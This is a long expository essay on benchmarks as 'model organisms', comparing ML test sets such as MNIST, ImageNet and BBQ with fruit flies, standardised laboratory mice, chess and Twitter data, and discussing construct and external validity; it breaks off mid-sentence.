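# Benchmarks as model organisms: when a convenient test case stands in for a real-world task

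## What a benchmark is and why it has been called a model organism

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of examples with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare how well systems perform a real-world task, such as maintaining software or advising a patient. Testing a system on the task itself is usually slow and expensive, so the benchmark stands in for it. Benchmark scores influence which models companies adopt and which research gets attention.

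Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, compared the most authoritative benchmarks to model organisms in biology. Biologists study species such as the fruit fly intensively because they are convenient, and hope that the findings hold for other species. Denton, Hanna and colleagues meant the comparison as a warning that a convenient case can hide the more complicated processes it stands for.

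### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a benchmark as having four parts. The learning problem defines what a system has to predict. The dataset supplies the examples and is split into a training set and an evaluation set. The metric scores the system's answers, and a public leaderboard ranks systems by score.

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998, is about the simplest case. A program has to name the digit in a small grey image. The set has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 pixels by 28 (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). Developers may do whatever they like with the training images, but the test images are for measurement only. The metric is the percentage of test digits that a program gets wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers who made MNIST, kept an informal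 leaderboard on a personal website. In February 1999 the error rates on it ranged from 12 per cent for a simple linear classifier to 0.7 per cent for the best neural network. Current methods get about 0.13 per cent wrong, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

The score is an average. For a system f and n test items, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, Freiesleben and Zezulka define the empirical error as

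R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a single answer (for MNIST, 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong). What researchers want to know is the expected error, the average penalty over an endless supply of new items from the same source. The empirical error is a good estimate of it on three conditions: the test items had no influence on the system, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Even when all of that holds, the conclusion reaches only as far as more digits of the same kind. A claim about reading handwriting in general needs further assumptions, and the formula does not supply them.

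Language models have strained this scheme. Their developers train them on huge crawls of the web, so an evaluator can neither know nor control what a model was trained on, as Moritz Hardt points out in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A model may do well because its training data included similar questions. Such cases lack a clean split between training and evaluation sets, but they still have a set of test items and a way to score the answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "benchmark" for just those two things.

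### From a task to a benchmark

MNIST is a benchmark of handwritten digits that can stand in for a real task, such as reading addresses for a post office. Its makers built it from digits that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had gathered from two thousand Census Bureau employees and five hundred high school students. They mixed the two groups, then scaled and centred every digit. The US Postal Service had earlier released 9,298 digit images, which were much harder to read. According to Hardt and Recht, people can read essentially all of MNIST but cannot recognise a noticeable fraction of the postal digits. An error rate of 0.7 per cent on MNIST is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on real mail.

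Turning a task into a benchmark takes three steps. Collection selects the cases that enter the dataset. For handwriting, this means deciding whose writing to gather, where to gather it, and what to discard. Annotation attaches a correct answer, or label, to each case. Scoring turns a system's answers into a number. At every step, people make choices that the task does not determine.

*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) shows how a task's meaning can change when researchers build a dataset for it. Researchers usually describe a language task informally and then specify it again with a dataset of examples. To get the examples, they must turn the description into an instruction that workers can follow. Schlangen illustrates this with entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another. The instruction might be to mark whether a situation that sentence A describes well could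 "normally" also fit sentence B. That is a reasonable thing to ask of a paid worker, but "normally" allows exceptions, which logical entailment rules out.

Schlangen also distinguishes verifying a finished dataset, which means checking that each label is correct, from validating it, which means arguing that the cases exemplify the task well. The field has much less of a standard procedure for validation. Suppose a dataset for image description contains only pictures of giraffes, each with an accurate caption. Every label would pass verification, but the dataset would exemplify only giraffe description, and a high score on it would be little evidence of an ability to describe images in general.

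NIST's February 2026 guidance, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of the latter include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Both measures still rely on questions, and a patient's conversation with a chatbot or a month of work on a piece of software may not resemble a set of questions at all.

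### The argument of Denton and colleagues

Denton and colleagues start from the idea that datasets are infrastructure, a term from the sociology of science for the tools and concepts that other work depends on and that people stop noticing while everything runs well. A training dataset shapes what a model learns and which categories it can tell apart, and it often comes with a definition of success. Once a dataset is established, its users tend to forget that somebody built it in a particular setting for particular purposes, and they treat it as a neutral scientific object.

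Some datasets then become the standard for comparison, and a better score on them becomes "synonymous with progress in the subfield". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), from the University of Oxford, describes researchers still reporting benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. For example, they take a model that scores well on a mathematics benchmark to have general mathematical reasoning ability.

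Denton and colleagues argue that this authority gives a benchmark the status of a model organism. They list practical traits for a model organism, which should be "readily available, easy to manipulate, and somewhat uncomplicated in form". MNIST fits this list well, since anyone can download it and use it without a post office's cooperation. Organisations still rely on benchmarks for similar reasons. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 with a draft of voluntary guidance, recommends them as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

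Denton and colleagues argue that the same low cost and availability leave the model organism open to "conceptual and empirical gaps". They cite Zeynep Tufekci's 2014 critique of social media research that relied on Twitter, then apply the point to machine learning, where a benchmark's collection process and its annotation and archival practices stand in for "more complicated data traces and machine learning tasks". This claim is stronger than saying that benchmarks simplify a task. On this view, the results of one particular procedure for gathering and labelling cases replace the task. One example is ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s. Its makers took candidate pictures from image search results, and paid online workers judged whether each picture showed the category in question. People say that a program with a high ImageNet score classifies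 images, but the score measures how closely the program matches the results of that procedure.

The comparison with model organisms takes up one paragraph of a short workshop paper, and it is an argument by analogy that the paper doesn't test. The rest of the paper sets out a research programme on the history of datasets, which includes studying how benchmarks become authoritative. The paragraph takes that authority as given. Denton and Hanna returned to the subject with other colleagues in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which also calls influential benchmarks "stand-ins" and disputes that they measure general ability, but it too is a position paper. An analogy can suggest how benchmarks might mislead, but only measurements from other work can show whether a given benchmark does, and by how much.

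Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also use the term "model organism". They apply it to an AI model that they have deliberately trained to have a known bad trait so that they can study the trait, rather than to a test that AI systems take, such as a benchmark.

### Conceptual and empirical gaps

Denton and colleagues do not define their two kinds of gap, but the literature on measurement offers a workable reading. A conceptual gap exists when the benchmark's definition of the task differs from that of the people who make claims about the task. This gap concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. An empirical gap exists when the benchmark's cases, or the scores on them, differ from those in real use. This gap concerns external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting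 where it was obtained. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat external validity as part of construct validity, but separating them is more useful here because the two gaps need different remedies, and new cases would not correct a wrong definition of the task.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in language models, shows a conceptual gap because its accuracy score doesn't distinguish stereotyping from bad reasoning. One item says, roughly, that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the passage doesn't say who is strong. Either a stereotype or bad reasoning might lead a model to answer "John".

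Desai and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If accuracy on BBQ measured bias, its ranking of models should resemble the rankings from other bias benchmarks more than those from reasoning benchmarks. Instead, the correlation was on average 0.15 stronger with the reasoning benchmarks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This has consequences outside the laboratory because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

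This test left out BBQ's separate bias score. The bias benchmarks also agreed poorly among themselves, so BBQ's weak correlation with them is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Desai and colleagues also did not control for the general ability that raises strong models' scores on almost every benchmark. It seems safe to conclude that BBQ accuracy depends heavily on reasoning, but it may also reflect bias.

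Nobody knows how many benchmarks have a gap of this kind, but the conditions for one are common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition at all, and the designers of slightly less than half reported no evidence or rationale for construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* also calls many benchmarks "largely useless", a stronger claim than these counts can support. When a definition is missing, the score may still measure the right thing, but outsiders have no agreed standard for checking whether it does.

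ImageNet is a clear example of an empirical gap. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues gathered new images, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them. The categories and the definition of the task were unchanged, but the models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the images were chosen. The ranking of the models, however, stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will be wrong.

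Recht's new images were also a benchmark, so the drop does not measure performance in actual use. The evaluation-deployment gap is the difference between a system's benchmark score and its performance in actual use, and it can result from either a conceptual or an empirical gap. Concern about it has reached governments. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by more than a hundred experts, which found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

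One benchmark can have both kinds of gap. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe WeatherBench, which compares weather-forecasting models, as a careful piece of work with prediction targets and metrics that meteorologists endorse. But its evaluations usually score a single predicted value, while an energy company planning its backup supply also needs to know how uncertain the forecast is. GraphCast, a machine-learning model that beat a leading operational system on several key WeatherBench metrics, does not estimate that uncertainty. WeatherBench's definition of forecasting is therefore too narrow for the company. WeatherBench also uses historical records in which physical models have filled in missing data and corrected errors, while a forecaster working live may have noisier and less complete observations. The company could add its own metric to WeatherBench to score uncertainty, but this would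 not change the input data.

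## What fruit flies and chess show about convenient test cases

What biologists learn from a model organism often holds for other species. Much of what geneticists know about inheritance came from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Decades before ImageNet, artificial intelligence researchers had a convenient test case in chess, which they called the "Drosophila of AI" from the 1960s on. Flies and chess have both been studied long enough to show in some detail what researchers gain and lose by using a convenient test case.

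### Why biologists chose flies, worms and mice

The term "model organism" came into wide use only with the genome projects of the 1990s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health named an official set for biomedical research, which included the fruit fly, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the zebrafish and the mouse. Biologists had already used most of these species in laboratories for a long time, and had chosen them largely for practical reasons.

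*Big Questions for Social Media Big Data* (Tufekci, 2014), the critique that Denton and colleagues cite, lists those reasons. The biology comes largely from a 1995 paper by the biologist Jessica Bolker, who argued that the convenient traits have drawbacks. A short life cycle gives quick results, but fast development suppresses mechanisms that operate in slower-growing species. Small animals are cheap to keep in large numbers, but a small body may have simplified or lost structures that larger relatives still have. Stereotyped development, in which every embryo goes through the same steps, makes it easy to see what an experiment has changed, but it also means researchers can learn little from the animal about how food or temperature alters development.

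Easy breeding in captivity may matter most. Bolker argued that animals that are easy to handle in a laboratory tend to have a "relative insensitivity to environmental influences". A species that breeds only under particular conditions tends to die out in the laboratory before it can become a model organism, which leaves the species least affected by their surroundings. A biologist who studies only these may conclude that genes matter more, and the environment less, than they do in most of nature. A larger or more careful sample of fruit flies would not correct this, because the bias comes from the choice of species.

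We can't tell from this argument how large the bias is, and for some questions the bias hardly matters. Biologists could map the descent of every cell in the roundworm from the fertilised egg because the worm develops in nearly the same way each time. They also discovered programmed cell death in the worm, a process that other animals share.

Tufekci uses the work of Barbara McClintock, a geneticist who studied maize, to show what research on the standard species can miss. In the 1940s McClintock found that some genetic elements move from one place on the chromosomes to another. Tufekci says other biologists at first disbelieved and disregarded the discovery, partly because maize was not a model organism at the time. McClintock would not have made the discovery in the more accepted species, where the mechanism was harder to see. She did not receive the Nobel Prize until 1983.

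The historian Nathaniel Comfort disputes the first part of this story in *The Tangled Field* (2001), a study of McClintock's work. Comfort argues that geneticists accepted fairly early that the elements moved, but doubted McClintock's larger theory that these elements control how an organism develops. Doubting that theory is different from dismissing evidence because it came from maize. The second part of the story holds up better. Biologists later found mobile elements in bacteria and fruit flies, so the standard species had the mechanism all along. It was easier to notice in maize, where it shows up as spots of colour on the kernels.

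Critics also fear that research on the standard species crowds out research on others. The evidence is mixed. In the journal *Genetics*, the share of articles on other species fell sharply after 1960, to 25 per cent in 2010. But a count across 817,239 publications found that the share using model organisms also fell, from about 26–28 per cent in the 1980s to 21–22 per cent in the 2010s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both counts and cautions that overall trends may not hold within a particular field.

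### How findings carry over from one species to another

A finding about flies helps medicine only if someone can justify applying it to people. The philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli analyse this step with two terms. An organism's representational scope is the range of other species to which findings about it may extend, and its representational target is the property or process it represents in those species. When a biologist uses zebrafish to learn how vertebrate embryos develop, the target is embryonic development and the scope is vertebrates.

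Ankeny and Leonelli use "model organism" for a species that represents a wide range of other organisms, is used to study many phenomena, and has a research community that supports it with stock centres, databases and shared techniques. Biologists also use species that are convenient for a single problem, which philosophers call Krogh organisms, after the physiologist August Krogh. The squid *Loligo*, for example, has a nerve fibre so large that physiologists could easily measure voltages in it, but they did not take the squid to represent animals in general.

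Target and scope also help describe benchmarks. MNIST's target is reading single digits, and its scope might be anything from similar digits to all handwriting. In these terms, Denton and colleagues warn that once a benchmark becomes authoritative, people widen its scope without offering an argument.

Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie take a rival view. They argue that a laboratory fly is a concrete sample from a larger group, and that biologists extrapolate from it as they would from any other sample. On this view, such organisms do not represent anything, unlike a set of equations, which represents a river because somebody has specified what the symbols stand for. Biologists support the extrapolation with background knowledge about how closely two species are related, whether evolution has conserved the mechanism in question, and how the population is structured.

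Ankeny and Leonelli object that this view relies on shared ancestry and neglects how scientists build up and maintain a model organism. Ancestry is also a limited justification, since two related species may have lived in very different environments. But on both views, scientists cannot simply assume that a finding about the organism also holds for the target. Lorenzo Sartori, who develops the representational view, holds that scientists must separately justify each link between a property of the organism and a property of the target.

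The specimen view has a practical advantage for someone judging a benchmark, because it prompts them to ask which larger group the cases come from. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, were not taken from mail.

Bolker distinguishes exemplars, which represent a whole group of species, from surrogates, which replace one particular target and must respond to an intervention as the target would. Drug research needs surrogates, such as the mice that stand in for human patients in drug trials. Much of the evidence on the drawbacks of choosing test cases for convenience comes from these mice.

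### What standardisation gains and loses

Laboratories make test animals more convenient by making them alike. Breeders produce strains of genetically near-identical mice, and laboratories give them the same cages, food and daily routine. Uniform animals vary less by chance, so a small experiment can detect an effect and fewer animals have to die. Textbooks also recommend standardisation to make results repeatable.

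A little algebra shows the cost. Suppose two strains of mice differ in some behaviour by an amount D, averaged over all ordinary laboratory conditions. Under one particular set of conditions j, meaning a certain room, cage type and experimenter, the difference is D + Iⱼ, where Iⱼ is whatever those conditions add or take away. An experiment that holds the conditions fixed observes

D + Iⱼ + e

where e is chance variation between individual mice. Testing more mice shrinks e but leaves Iⱼ as it was. If the experimenter spreads the mice over k independent sets of conditions, the result contains the average of k such terms, and the variance of that average is only 1/k of the variance of a single one. A strictly standardised experiment can therefore give a very precise answer that holds only in the room where it took place.

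Agreeing on a protocol is not enough for laboratories to solve the problem. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* describes a study by John Crabbe and colleagues, who standardised everything they could think of across three North American laboratories. The mice left the same supplier on the same day, and the experimenters wore the same kind of gloves. Which laboratory tested the mice still had a large effect on their behaviour, and small genetic effects depended strongly on the surroundings and on handling.

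In 2009 S. Helene Richter, Joseph Garner and Hanno Würbel asked whether deliberately varying conditions would do better than keeping them uniform. They used existing data on three strains of mice, tested in three laboratories, with two types of cage and at three different times. Each combination of laboratory, cage and time was one replicate of the same experiment under uniform conditions, and on the traditional view all 18 replicates should have agreed. According to Purdue University's press release on the study, *Mice and men should have more in common in clinical trials* (2009), the replicates contained nearly ten times as many false positives as chance would produce. These were cases where two strains appeared to behave differently when they should not have. When the researchers regrouped the data so that each comparison drew mice of every strain from every environment, the false positives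 fell to the number expected by chance.

Garner attributed this to mice responding to cues that people cannot detect. An experimenter's smell might stress the mice in one laboratory, and the researchers there could mistake the result for the effect of a treatment. In the notation above, the smell is part of Iⱼ. Würbel told Katsnelson, in *Are lab standards harmful?*, that perfect standardisation would be the wrong goal even if it were possible: "If variation is zero, then every experiment turns into a single case study."

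However, the experiment only regrouped data on 432 mice from a 2004 paper, and nobody ran the mixed design with live animals. Every mixed group also drew on the same set of environments, so the groups were bound to agree better than separate laboratories would.

In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (2011), Richter, Garner and colleagues ran the harder test in six laboratories. Each laboratory ordered 64 female mice of two strains, 384 in all, and put them through five behavioural tests. Half the mice in each laboratory were 12 weeks old and had the same nesting material. The other half varied in age (8 or 16 weeks) and cage contents (a shelter or climbing structures). The researchers then compared how much the difference between the strains varied between laboratories under each design.

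Variation helped only slightly. Over 29 behavioural measures, the strain differences were somewhat more consistent between laboratories in the varied design (p = 0.049), but the advantage was no longer significant once the analysis included the position of the cages on the rack (p = 0.076). Even these results may overstate the evidence for variation, because the measures are not independent. A mouse that spends more of a test in the corners of a box, for example, spends less of it in the centre. In both designs the laboratories still disagreed substantially, and sometimes about the direction of an effect. In the varied design, DBA/2 mice explored a new object for longer than the other strain in Giessen but for less time in Zürich.

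The 2009 diagnosis therefore looks sounder than its remedy. Varying two factors cannot cover everything that differs between six laboratories. Shared protocols can still help. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* cites a study of drug effects in mice in which they substantially reduced the variation between laboratories. But the results may then hold only under the conditions the laboratories share.

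A benchmark is about as standardised as a test can be. Every laboratory uses the same items and scoring rule, so results repeat almost exactly, but they all include the same condition-specific effect, Iⱼ. Adding test items of the same kind reduces only the random error, e. Recht and colleagues' new images for ImageNet in effect supplied a second set of conditions.

### Mice with wild microbes

Another remedy is to change the stand-in. Standard laboratory mice live in filtered, sterilised surroundings, free of many of the bacteria, viruses and parasites that infect mice elsewhere. This protects the colonies and removes a source of variation, but Fiege and Langlois (2022) point out in *Embracing the heterogeneity of natural viruses in mouse studies* that it also leaves the mice with an underdeveloped immune system. That is a serious defect in a stand-in for human patients, who have been exposed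 to germs all their lives.

Rosshart, Herz and colleagues (2019), in *Laboratory mice born to wild mice have natural microbiota*, transferred embryos of C57BL/6, the most common laboratory strain, into wild female mice. The pups, which they called wildlings, had the laboratory strain's genes but picked up their wild mothers' microbes, which remained stable over five generations. After a seven-day course of antibiotics, the wildlings' gut microbes recovered fully within 14 days, while those of ordinary laboratory mice did not recover, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Microbiomes of Lab Mice Take a Walk on the Wild Side*.

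The researchers then tested wildlings with two treatments that had worked in rodents and failed in people. One was an antibody that activates CD28, a molecule on immune cells. In laboratory animals it multiplied the cells that calm inflammation, but in the first human trial it set off a life-threatening inflammatory reaction. Like the human volunteers, wildlings had an inflammatory response, and their calming cells did not multiply. The other treatment blocked TNF-alpha, a signalling molecule in inflammation, to treat septic shock. It rescued laboratory mice from a lethal dose of bacterial toxin but failed in wildlings, as it had in patients.

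The researchers suggested that wildlings could have prevented both failed trials. The CD28 result is good evidence for this, since the wildlings reproduced a specific and unexpected reaction. The TNF result is weaker evidence, because an animal that responded poorly to every treatment would have produced the same result. Both treatments were already known to have failed, so the experiment doesn't show how often wildlings would wrongly reject a drug that works in people. A drug developer would want to know that before switching to wildlings.

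More natural mice also bring back some of the problems that standardisation removed. Fiege and Langlois describe a related method in which laboratory mice share cages with pet-shop mice. On average, 22 per cent of the laboratory mice die in the process, and over three years the researchers counted 153 combinations of pathogens in the survivors. *Soil-derived microbiota induces T regulatory cells and protect against mouse colitis* describes naturalised models, including wildlings, as difficult to replicate. One response is to standardise again at a more realistic level. *Laboratory mice engrafted with natural gut microbiota possess a wildling-like phenotype* proposes transplanting gut microbes from wildlings into ordinary laboratory mice and making that the new norm.

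### How chess became the Drosophila of AI

When the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in 1965, he called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces how the phrase became part of the field's lore. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, used it in print in 1973, and by the end of the decade it appeared regularly in the literature.

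Researchers usually defended the choice of chess by citing qualities of the game itself. Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, noted that it has sharply defined moves and a clear goal, and that it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. But draughts and Go also have clear rules and a clear winner, and Ensmenger argues that chess won out because of what people had already built around it. Chess had a standard notation, so programmers could easily use records of past games, openings and endgames. Tournaments had settled rules, and players had numerical ratings. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's defended the comparison with Drosophila because the same ratings could measure the progress of machines.

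Chess also had prestige. Simon and a co-author wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In the terms used above, the target was human reasoning and the scope was nearly everything people think about, but little evidence supported a claim that broad.

The method that came to dominate was minimax. A program using it looks a few moves ahead, gives each position it reaches a rough score, and works backwards on the assumption that both players choose well. High scores favour White and low scores favour Black. The value V of a position p is then

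V(p) = the highest V(p′) if White is to move, or the lowest V(p′) if Black is to move

where p′ stands for each position that one move can reach. Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, Black's two possible replies lead to scores of +3 and −2. After B, they lead to +1 and 0. Black will pick the lower score each time, so A is worth −2, B is worth 0, and White plays B. The rough scores at the end of the search often come from counting pieces: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

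No computer can search a whole game this way. With about 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns in a typical master game, there are more than 10¹³⁰ lines of play. Shannon therefore described two shortcuts. A program could examine all plausible moves to a limited depth or follow only the most promising lines, as strong human players do. Shannon preferred the selective approach and expected the brute-force one to play slowly and badly, but the version he described in detail in his 1950 article was the brute-force one.

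Brute force suited the conditions of computer chess. It was easy to program, it tolerated errors, and every faster computer made it stronger without any new idea about chess. In 1958 Simon and two colleagues added alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the result. After a program combining brute force with alpha-beta pruning won computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost abandoned the selective approach. Tournaments rewarded wins, and from 1980 there was a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Neither rewarded playing in a way that explained human thought, which Simon and Allen Newell had said in 1958 would make computer chess worthwhile.

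IBM's Deep Blue, which used 480 custom chips and examined 200 million positions per second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That year John McCarthy, a founder of AI and a pioneer of computer chess, complained in *Science* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

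### What chess research produced

Ensmenger largely agrees with McCarthy. Computer chess produced hundreds of academic papers and thousands of programs but, in Ensmenger's view, few fundamental insights into either computation or the mind. It also never led to a second line of research as the fruit fly did, when biologists brought wild varieties into the laboratory and took their own work outdoors to study how genes vary in natural populations.

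That verdict seems a little harsh. Researchers used chess to refine alpha-beta pruning, a general method for searching games in which two players take turns. Chess also refuted the once widespread assumption that strong play is a sign of general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter concluded from Deep Blue's match that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. This precedent is a reason for caution about inferring general ability from a high score on one test.

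Ensmenger's history also came out before the most productive period of research on games. At the time, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, because Go offers too many moves for minimax to search effectively. Some researchers hoped that this difficulty would force them to find more general methods, and it did. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by combining search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions. The Computer History Museum uses that victory to illustrate the rise of deep learning, the approach behind current AI. A successor, AlphaZero, then used a single algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

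McCarthy's complaint therefore applies better to how researchers used chess than to chess itself. When researchers only had to win at one game, they could do it with a specialised method. That method's failure on a second game showed how narrow it was, and a third game gave some evidence that its replacement was more general. All three games still have fixed rules, full information and an undisputed winner, and many real tasks have none of these.

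### Where the analogy breaks down

Biologists have a reason to expect that a finding about mice will hold for people before anyone has checked, because the two species inherited many of the same mechanisms from a common ancestor. A set of test questions and a doctor's work have no such shared ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for neural networks that scientists study in place of animals. Without a shared evolutionary history, it is unclear which systems the networks represent and in what respect. The problem is at least as serious for benchmarks, because a benchmark is a different kind of thing from the activity it stands for.

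A benchmark can support conclusions about a real task without common ancestry. If the test items are a fair sample of real cases, such as images of envelopes drawn at random from the mail, ordinary statistics justifies generalizing to the rest of the mail. A record of past scores that correctly predicted performance in use would also help. But somebody has to draw the sample or keep the record, whereas model organisms are already related to humans through evolution. Even common ancestry guarantees little, as the CD28 trial showed.

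The comparison is also inexact. In a biologist's experiment, the fly is both the thing under study and the stand-in, whereas in machine learning the AI system is under study and the benchmark stands in for the task. A benchmark therefore resembles the cage and the behavioural test as much as the mouse, which is why the experiments on standardisation are so relevant to it.

The most important difference is that AI developers optimise their systems against benchmarks and gain directly from higher scores. Laboratory life also changes animals, and geneticists deliberately turned the variable wild fly into a uniform strain, but they did this to make it better suited to mapping genes. They gained nothing from a fly that scored well as a substitute for a human. Suppose that a system's score is the sum of its ability at the task and an advantage peculiar to the benchmark. A developer who tries many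 versions and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to select for both. The more versions the developer tries, the larger the peculiar advantage is likely to become, and no one can tell from the score alone how much of the gain comes from that advantage.

Deep Blue is an extreme case of optimising for a test. IBM tuned it to beat one opponent, and some observers described it as a machine for playing against Kasparov rather than for playing chess. It played six games in the match, too few for an official rating, and IBM then took it apart. Optimisation does not always go this far. Developers had competed on ImageNet for years before Recht and colleagues collected their new images, yet the models that did better on the original images also did better on the new ones. The risk of optimising for the test case has no close counterpart in the biology from which Denton and colleagues took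 their comparison, so McCarthy had to invent one, the racing fruit fly.

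## Twitter as the standard case in social media research

Denton and colleagues took their comparison from social science. In the early 2010s, researchers interested in how people behave on social media often studied Twitter, a service for short public messages renamed X in 2023. In 2014 Tufekci called Twitter the field's *Drosophila melanogaster* and warned against treating what happens on one convenient platform as typical of social media in general. Other researchers have quantified parts of this concern by comparing Twitter's free data with the complete record and testing findings from Twitter on other platforms.

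### Why so many researchers used Twitter

Tufekci counted papers at ICWSM, a leading conference on social media research. Almost half of its 72 full papers in 2013 relied mainly or entirely on Twitter data. Only about 5 per cent were about Facebook, the largest platform, and nearly all of those had Facebook data scientists among their authors. Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, searched the titles and abstracts of 2,139 contributions to the same conference and found that 45.7 per cent of those from 2012 to 2016 mentioned Twitter. The two counts measure slightly different things, because a paper can mention Twitter without using its data.

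Researchers could see almost everything that happened on Twitter. Tufekci cites estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of Twitter users kept their profiles private, compared with more than half of Facebook users. The data were also easy to process because messages had at most 140 characters, accounts were either wholly public or wholly private, and users had only a few functions. They could retweet a message (pass it on), mention another account, or add a hashtag, a word marked with # that labels a topic.

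*How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016) says that Twitter became the standard source because of its convenient API, the interface through which a program can request data, not because of its popularity or the quality of its data. As with the fruit fly, researchers chose it for practical reasons, which don't guarantee that people behave on Twitter as they do elsewhere.

### Bias in mechanisms and bias in samples

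Fewer than 20 per cent of Americans used Twitter in 2014, and they were not a random selection. Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the groups it under-represents. Tufekci's central claim is that weighting would not be enough, because the choice of platform also affects which mechanisms researchers see. Even a Twitter sample that perfectly matched the adult population would show only how people behave on Twitter.

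An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that 10 per cent of younger people and 4 per cent of older people pass on political news when they use Twitter, and that 80 per cent of a Twitter sample is young. The sample gives an overall rate of 8.8 per cent. If only 40 per cent of the population is young, weighting brings the estimate down to 6.4 per cent. But on Facebook, where their audience is family and old friends, the same two groups might pass on political news at rates of 3 and 5 per cent. The rate for the population would then be 4.2 per cent. In symbols, the estimate is

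Σ w₉ r₉

where w₉ is the share of group g in the population and r₉ is how often members of that group do the thing in question. Weighting corrects w₉. It leaves r₉ as it was on Twitter.

Several features of Twitter might change r₉. Messages were short and quickly gave way to newer ones, and strangers could read them. The service also worked well on phones with a poor connection, which made it a natural choice at a demonstration. Blogs and Facebook allowed longer texts and conversations that developed over days.

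Twitter's one-way follows matter especially for how news travels. One person could follow another without being followed back, while a Facebook friendship needed both people's consent. A journalist in London could therefore follow an activist in Cairo who had never heard of the journalist. Such links can connect close-knit groups that otherwise have little contact, and network researchers call a connection like this a bridge.

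Tufekci illustrates the consequences with a 2012 report by Aday and colleagues on the Arab uprisings. The report studied tweets that contained both hashtags associated with the uprisings and links shortened with bit.ly. It concluded that these links acted as a bridge, carrying information from the countries in revolt to the outside world. Tufekci accepts the finding but objects to extending it to all social media, because Twitter's one-way following makes bridges unusually easy to form. The finding also does not show that bridging was the main use of Twitter in the uprisings. Protesters may also have used it to organise among themselves, which a dataset of only shortened links would barely capture.

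The same distinction applies to benchmarks. Rebuilding MNIST from a random sample of the digits on real envelopes would remove the sample bias. But a program taking the test would still receive each digit already cut out and centred, so its score would not measure whether it can find the digits on an envelope.

### How a collection rule can create a finding

Many researchers collected tweets by hashtag. Tufekci argues that this amounts to selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome under study. A political scientist who examines only revolutions makes the same mistake. The revolutions may all have followed a rise in food prices, but the political scientist cannot tell whether such rises usually lead to revolution without also looking at countries where prices rose and no revolution followed.

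A hashtag dataset contains only tweets whose writers chose to add the hashtag, and those people may differ from people who don't. Tufekci followed two hashtags for two years and sampled their tweets three times. About 99% of tweets with #jan25, named after the first day of the Egyptian protests, supported the revolution, and 1% were neutral. With #Bahrain, about 80% supported the uprising there, 15% strongly opposed it and 5% were neutral. Opponents in Bahrain fought over the hashtag, while those in Egypt seem to have left it to the revolution's supporters. A researcher using the same method on both datasets might get different answers about whether angry messages spread faster than calm ones.

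The Gezi Park protests in Turkey produced a more striking error. Use of the 20 main protest hashtags rose steeply on 30 May 2013, when the protests began, and had dropped off by 3 June. The protests continued and even intensified, and many people on Twitter talked about little else, but they had stopped adding the hashtags. Once everybody knew the topic, a hashtag wasted some of a tweet's 140 characters, and protesters told Tufekci that they used hashtags to draw attention to a subject rather than to discuss it. Anyone looking only at a graph of the hashtag counts would wrongly conclude that the protests had ended or that people had lost interest.

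The graph shows a product of two quantities:

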